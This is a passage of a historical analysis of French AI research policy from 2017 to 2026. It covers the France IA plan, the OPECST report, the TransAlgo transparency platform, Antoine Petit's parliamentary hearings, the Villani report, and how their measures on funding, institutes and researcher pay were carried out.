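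The figure of 5,300 researchers includes lawyers, economists and sociologists who study AI, and de Ganay and Gillot warned that the total changed considerably depending on whether one counted them. They had an earlier version of the inventory, with 230 teams and 240 start-ups but the same number of researchers. The total was evidently an estimate, since the later version added about 20 teams without changing it.

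The number of start-ups is also a poor measure of their size. Between January 2014 and October 2016, about 30 French AI start-ups raised a total of $108 million, while eight British ones raised $900 million.

On 21 March the government announced eleven measures. Four dealt mainly with research:

- France would coordinate a bid for a European "flagship" project on AI, worth €1 billion and part-funded by the European Union;
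- a new programme under PIA 3 would identify, attract and keep the best researchers;
- the state would finance shared infrastructure for research;
- a group of public and private partners would choose or create an interdisciplinary AI centre.

Three of these clearly resemble the research group's proposals, but without the figures. The talent programme had no set number of grants, and the government did not commit to the €150 million for infrastructure or the €70 million for the centre. It also left out the programme for projects with other disciplines. The €1 billion on offer was money that France would have to compete for in Europe.

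The other measures were more specific. Public and private investors would put more than €25 million into each of ten start-ups within five years. By the end of 2017, five industries, including health and car-making, would draw up AI strategies, and the government would call for proposals for platforms where companies could share data. AI would become a priority in every public scheme to support innovation. The data protection authority, CNIL, would finish a public debate on the ethics of algorithms in October, and France Stratégie would start consultations on jobs by the summer. A strategic committee would carry out the working groups' recommendations.

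### OPECST's report

OPECST adopted its report on 14 March, a week before these announcements, but de Ganay and Gillot updated the text before it came out in April. They regretted that the government's exercise had come too late to influence France's ten-year strategies for research and higher education. The complaint was fair, because those strategies guided public research well beyond one government's time in office.

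The report shows Inria's influence in several places. The two rapporteurs singled out Inria and the atomic energy commission, the CEA, when they explained the international reputation of French AI research. They described the work of Orpailleur, an Inria team in Nancy that extracts knowledge from large databases. They also summarised at length the recommendations on robotics from CERNA, the ethics think tank that Inria had helped to create. Their call to strengthen public research and encourage it to cooperate with companies is close to what Braunschweig had asked for, although many other witnesses wanted the same.

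Petit had a more direct link to OPECST, since he sat on its scientific council. But none of the report's fifteen proposals is easy to trace to him.

The rapporteurs were more dismissive of the dangers of AI than Inria had been. They wrote that no serious argument supported the open letter of January 2015, in which hundreds of researchers and entrepreneurs had warned of potential risks. This was unfair, because the letter came with a detailed list of research problems.

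### TransAlgo

The rapporteurs also welcomed TransAlgo, a new Inria platform for research on making algorithms transparent and accountable. The idea followed from an October 2016 law that required public authorities to tell people when an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them, and to explain its rules on request. A few weeks later, the senator Sylvie Robert raised the case of Admission Post-Bac, the system that assigned school leavers to university courses, sometimes by lottery. One proposal was to publish its source code.

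Publication can work for such a system because people wrote its rules, but it achieves much less with a neural network. At the OPECST hearing, the computer scientist Jean-Daniel Kant imagined a bank explaining a loan refusal by telling the customer that neuron 39 and connection 48 were below 0.4. The explanation might be accurate, but the customer could not use it to judge or contest the decision.

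In December 2016 Jacques Serris and Ilarion Pavel, of a council that advises the economy ministry, recommended that the state learn to test and check algorithms, but did not propose any new regulation specifically for them. According to de Ganay and Gillot, Lemaire's department then asked Inria to run a scientific platform for this purpose, with support from the Institut Mines-Télécom and the digital advisory council. The platform, TransAlgo, began work in January 2017 under Nozha Boujemaa, Petit's adviser on big data, with researchers from the CNRS, the CEA, Sciences Po and elsewhere. Its subjects included how to explain an algorithm's results, how to detect discrimination, and how bias enters through data as well as code.

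TransAlgo was a sensible response to the 2016 law, which had created a right to explanations before anyone knew how to explain the most complicated systems. But as a research platform, it could not force companies to open their software to inspection. Finished tools or audits from its first months are hard to find. The clearest early development came in April 2017, when the state's investment programme accepted a related project, i2-DRIVE. Boujemaa also led this ten-year data science and AI institute at Université Paris-Saclay, which had 14 academic partners.

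### Ezratty's criticism

Ten days after the closing event, Ezratty published *Les hauts et les bas du plan France intelligence artificielle*, a long and mostly disappointed review. He admired the inventory and the speed of the work, but argued that France IA had produced a survey instead of a strategy. He thought the organisers, with 559 participants to please, had included something for everyone and made no real choices. He would have preferred a single ambitious goal, such as making France the first country to equip a medium-sized city with autonomous electric vehicles. He also thought the plan neglected hardware, including specialised chips for neural networks, although the CEA and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics were strong in this area.

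His complaint that no action had an owner, a budget or a date was too sweeping. Six of the eleven measures had deadlines, and CNIL and France Stratégie were each responsible for one. The research group had costed all its proposals. But he was right about the four research measures, which mattered most to Inria. They had no deadlines and no definite French budget.

Ezratty also objected that the research group had set its priorities without a single "client" of research. He was nearly right, since the only member from a company was François Pachet, who ran a Sony research laboratory in Paris. The group could have answered that few large French companies did upstream AI research, so there were few clients to invite, and that companies in the 1990s would hardly have asked for deep learning. This is a good argument for funding many fields, but a weaker defence of the list of 36 topics. The list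 includes "optimisation", "vision" and "deep learning", so it rules out very little and would not have helped a minister choose among the topics.

He was harder on Villani and Petit than the evidence warrants when he wrote that neither had the industrial experience to judge the plan critically. Petit had never run a company, but he had spent years negotiating with companies, first as Inria's deputy chief executive and then as its head.

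The organisers had no good answer to criticism of the timing. Ezratty doubted that anyone would carry out a plan from a government at the end of its term, and the minister who had started the exercise had already left. In his foreword to the press kit, Hollande presented the strategy only as a set of "first answers" and a tool for making policy, which at least left his successor free to use it. The next government kept some of the ideas but asked Villani to write a new report.

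## Petit's public case and the Villani report, 2017–2018

Emmanuel Macron won the presidential election in May 2017, and Villani entered parliament a month later as a member of Macron's party. In September the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, gave Villani six months to report on AI. Before the report was due, Macron nominated Petit to head the CNRS. The constitution required Petit to appear before a committee of each house, and the two committees could block the appointment if three-fifths of their combined votes went against him. He spoke to the deputies on 16 January 2018 and to the senators the next morning. The minutes of these hearings are the fullest record of what Petit argued in public in the year after France IA.

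### Excellence first, then industry

Petit gave both committees nearly the same opening statement. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 22* (2018), he called scientific excellence the basis of everything else. He said good basic research lets an institute form partnerships with companies and gives its scientists something useful to tell the government and the public. Companies bring problems that expose new scientific obstacles, so he thought it was out of date to set basic research against technology transfer.

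Petit cited Inria as evidence, saying that more than half of the researchers it hired each year were not French, that large companies had signed partnerships with it, and that the number of start-ups created each year had doubled. He gave no figures for the start-ups, but Inria's contract with the state required the number to double.

The argument is plausible, since companies do seek out good scientists. But excellence may be necessary for transfer and still not sufficient. The inspectors who audited Inria had found that its promotion criteria gave researchers little reason to spend time on companies, and Petit said little about how to reward those who did.

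When a deputy asked Petit how to get French companies to invest more in research, he replied that foreign companies were often more used to working with academics and easier to work with. He added that there were exceptions and that French companies were changing.

He also blamed public institutions. A start-up cannot wait six months while lawyers for the CNRS and then a university examine an agreement, because by then it may have closed or no longer need the help. And if the state judges each institution by the value of the contracts it manages, institutions that share a laboratory will fight over who manages the next one. This was a good explanation of the rivalry between Inria and the CNRS that the inspectors had criticised. He told the senators that the right measure was the wealth created for the country, not the CNRS's income. That is a better goal, but a ministry would struggle to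 trace the wealth created by one piece of free software, whereas it can add up contracts every year.

### Pay, departures and double positions

Petit told the deputies that researchers' pay was a slightly taboo subject in France. He said a new researcher, ten or twelve years after leaving school, earned at best €2,500 a month before deductions, and a neighbouring country might offer double. He gave the senators a figure of €4,000 for the foreign offer, so neither comparison should be taken as a statistic. Some young researchers in the Paris region needed their parents to guarantee their rent. The CNRS had decided to pay all its young researchers a bonus, but he thought this was not enough.

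He thought that researchers deciding where to work wanted good colleagues and a tolerable place to live, as well as money. He complained to the senators that the Saclay plateau, the research district south of Paris, was deserted after seven in the evening, while the shops at the Swiss technical university in Lausanne were open at eleven at night.

This made him fairly relaxed about researchers leaving, as long as people moved in both directions. He thought France could not expect to recruit foreign researchers if it refused to let its own leave, but that it would be a catastrophe if foreigners stopped coming. According to the minutes of the Sénat (2018), two-thirds of Inria's scientific staff were on fixed-term contracts, but Petit rejected the word "precarious" because people leaving Inria received between ten and twenty job offers from private laboratories. He thought the country gained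 when people with doctorates joined companies.

A year earlier, Braunschweig had told OPECST that foreign companies' offers to French researchers were part of the greatest challenge facing French AI. The two positions are compatible, but Petit's test is too loose for a field as small as AI. If ten young foreigners arrive and two senior French researchers leave, the balance looks healthy, but an Inria project-team depends on its leader, and the newcomers may have lost the people they came to work with. Petit's remark about job offers also fit computer science much better than most of the CNRS. He accepted this, saying that institutions should not hire people on temporary contracts in fields where they had no prospects afterwards.

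As a remedy, Petit preferred double positions, which the France IA research group had already recommended. He cited Yann LeCun, who had run Facebook's AI research while remaining a professor at New York University. Such positions raise questions about who owns the results, but Petit thought that if the Americans had resolved them, France could too.

To illustrate the appeal with invented figures, suppose a researcher earning €2,500 a month goes half-time and takes a half-time job at a company that would pay €6,000 for full-time work. The researcher now earns €1,250 + €3,000 = €4,250, more than the foreign offer of €4,000, and the institute's wage bill for the post falls by half. However, the institute also loses half of the researcher's time, and the company will probably want a say in how the other half is spent. The arrangement works around low public pay more than it fixes it, and does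 nothing for a historian whom no company wants to hire. Petit admitted that it would not suit every discipline, and told the deputies that double positions were among the slightly improvised solutions that kept France attractive.

### What he said about AI

AI appears once in each opening statement, in a list of twelve subjects on which the CNRS could advise the government and the public. The items on either side of it are food and "smart" cities, countryside and factories.

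Villani was already writing his report on AI when Senator Marie-Pierre Monier asked Petit what place he would give to AI research and how AI might affect society. The committee's chair, Catherine Morin-Desailly, recalled that Petit had once told senators France was a champion at producing reports on AI but did not invest enough in the research. This is the most pointed remark about AI policy attributed to Petit in these years, though the wording is Morin-Desailly's.

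Petit replied that he would not use the CNRS to promote his own disciplines, and hoped that his honesty would not lead him to penalise them. He named no sum and no programme. His short opening statements are therefore good evidence that he thought about research policy in general terms, such as pay, mobility and partnerships, and expected AI to benefit along with everything else. It is hard to judge from them how important he thought AI was, because he was asking to lead an organisation with 11,000 permanent researchers, most of whom worked on other subjects and would have had reason to worry if a computer scientist dwelt on AI.

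He said that an algorithm fundamentally does what it is told to do. He was discussing the effects of AI in relation to Admission Post-Bac, the system for assigning university places, and its replacement, Parcoursup. He thought Admission Post-Bac had been neither fair nor unfair, because it carried out politicians' choices. He believed the criteria should be debated and then made public, but that publishing the source code would not help most people, who could not read it.

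This is right about Parcoursup but misleading about machine learning, because nobody tells a trained network how to treat each new case. Gérard Berry, another computer scientist, at the Collège de France, had raised the problem four months earlier at a meeting of OPECST's scientific council, to which Petit also belonged. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 003* (2017), Berry said that nobody really knows how machine-learning algorithms work or how to characterise their results, and asked who would be responsible if a doctor relied on one and made a wrong diagnosis. Petit's formula holds whoever chose the rules responsible, which does not answer Berry's question.

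Petit was more forceful about education. When a deputy asked how the CNRS could help young people to recognise false news, he called it "dramatic" that French teenagers received no real education in digital technology. He said this was why decision-makers, especially politicians, sometimes had gaps in their own knowledge. He added that anyone could now fake an image or a sound recording and attribute any nonsense to anybody. This was slightly exaggerated in January 2018, when a convincing fake still took some skill, but it has since become more accurate. He also said that Inria could trace false stories to their origin if it had a little time, but a false story can do most of its damage before then.

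The deputies on the committee approved his nomination by 37 votes to none, with one abstention. In the Senate, 25 members took part and all 16 valid votes were in his favour. He took office on 24 January, according to CIFAR's biography, *Antoine Petit*, which also lists him among the international scientific advisers to Canada's AI strategy.

### The Villani report

Villani's report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, came out at the end of March 2018. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) covered much more than research, including data, jobs, the environment and defence, and chose four strategic sectors on which the state should concentrate. On the subjects that Petit had discussed in January, the two compare as follows:

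| Subject | Petit, January 2018 | Villani report, March 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-career pay | Too low; no target | Double it, as a minimum |
| Work in both sectors | More double positions | More shared work, with time in industry counting towards a public career |
| Institutes | Fewer layers of institutions | A national network of interdisciplinary AI institutes |
| Ethics | Public debate on the criteria, then transparency | Audits, research on explanation, discrimination impact assessments and a body for AI ethics |
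| Education | Digital education for all teenagers | Stronger mathematics and computing; three times as many people trained in AI |

Petit and Villani agreed most closely on pay and on work with companies. Both thought French administration slowed down researchers who wanted to work with business. At the scientific council's meeting in September, Villani had described colleagues who lost a year negotiating with the regional companies that commercialise public research.

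Petit and Villani differed on creating new institutes. Petit compared French research to a game of pick-up sticks, and asked the deputies to avoid adding sticks and try to remove some. Villani wanted several new institutes, with a national body to coordinate them. Petit was talking about research as a whole and might have made an exception for AI, but the risk he described was real, because an AI institute in a city that already had a university, a CNRS laboratory and an Inria centre would add another partner to every agreement.

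The report also took a more cautious view of foreign companies than Petit, who had cited Inria's partnership with Facebook as a sign of success. The report's introduction criticises an agreement between Microsoft and the education ministry, and the domestic intelligence service's use of software from the American company Palantir. It also warns that European companies, convinced they have already lost the race, often turn to the American giants at the expense of local start-ups. The views differ partly because an institute gains a well-equipped partner from such an agreement, while a government has to worry about depending on that partner.

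The chapter on ethics starts with the problem that Petit left out of his answer to the senators. Under its first heading, "open the black box", it proposes audits and research on explanation, the subject of Inria's TransAlgo platform.

### Influence or agreement?

Some of Inria's influence on the report is well documented. Schoenauer, co-leader of the TAO team, is listed first among the mission's six members, and Villani told OPECST's scientific council that Schoenauer was assisting him as a recognised expert. Villani writes in the preface that the team worked on the mission full-time, so Inria must have released Schoenauer for it, presumably with Petit's approval.

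Villani also names the France IA report first among the sources he started from, followed by the OPECST report and the work of CNIL, the data protection authority. He had sat on France IA's orientation committee and Schoenauer had belonged to its research group, so both carried the ideas of 2017 directly into the new mission.

There is no such evidence for Petit's own arguments. The research group had already complained about pay and working conditions, and recommended double positions, ten months before he raised them in parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017) records that Villani presented his interim findings to OPECST on 7 December 2017, so by January Petit could just as easily have been repeating Villani's points as Villani repeating his. Most likely both were repeating what French computer scientists had been telling each other for years.

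The proposal for a body on AI ethics is an intermediate case. At the September meeting Claudie Haigneré, a former astronaut and research minister, suggested a national or European committee on digital ethics, and said Inria and some alliances of research organisations had raised the idea. Villani chaired the meeting, so he knew Inria favoured such a committee. But he had also read CNIL's work on the ethics of algorithms, and any of these sources could have persuaded him.

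### What became of the France IA measures

Macron announced the national strategy on 29 March 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. The minutes of a later OPECST meeting at the Assemblée nationale describe this sum as additional funding for the strategy, and compare it with a press estimate of $13.5 billion over three years for the Chinese government. The French sum was much smaller, but the state alone now promised about three times as much each year as Braunschweig of Inria had asked for from all sources.

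In November 2018 the government set out the research part of the strategy and gave Inria the job of coordinating it. The state's contribution was €665 million by 2022, or €133 million a year if spread over five years. The France IA research group had asked for €107 million a year. The two programmes did not cover exactly the same things, but French researchers had received roughly the amount they asked for.

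Three of the four research measures from March 2017 took shape in this programme:

- France IA's single interdisciplinary centre became four institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, which the government selected in 2019. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were among the founding partners of the Paris institute, despite the Villani report's worries about American companies.
- The shared infrastructure included Jean Zay, a supercomputer that opened to researchers in 2019. It stands in a CNRS computing centre near Paris, so the organisation that Petit now led received one of the programme's largest pieces of equipment.
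- The plan to attract and keep the best researchers became a programme of funded chairs, many of them at the four institutes.

The fourth measure, the bid for a €1 billion European flagship, failed. In 2019 the European Commission paid for preparatory work on six possible flagships. One was on AI, but a German institute led it. The Commission then dropped the scheme from its next research programme without launching any of the six. If France had relied on this money, as it nearly did in the March 2017 announcement, its researchers would have received very little.

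CNIL finished its public debate on algorithms in December 2017, two months late, and France Stratégie published a report on AI and work in March 2018. The new strategy had a national coordinator, which partly addressed Ezratty's complaint that nobody was in charge of the old one.

Double positions and pay took longer because they required changes to the law. A law of May 2019 let public researchers spend up to half their time working for a company, instead of a fifth. For pay, the government prepared a multi-year research law, and Petit and Villani finally worked together on policy. They led the working group on research funding with Sylvie Retailleau, president of Université Paris-Saclay, as Villani told a joint hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Parliament passed the law in November 2020, and from 2021 new researchers earned at least twice the minimum wage, about €3,100 a month. That was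 roughly a quarter more than the figure Petit had complained about, but well short of the doubling that Villani had called a minimum.

Inria's role outlasted the first strategy. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview published around the Paris AI summit that February, describes the institute as coordinating the strategy's higher education and research component, with its own director for the AI programme. Petit led the CNRS until his second term ended on 8 February 2026, and his post was still vacant when a committee of the Assemblée nationale (2026) met to consider Macron's choice of successor.
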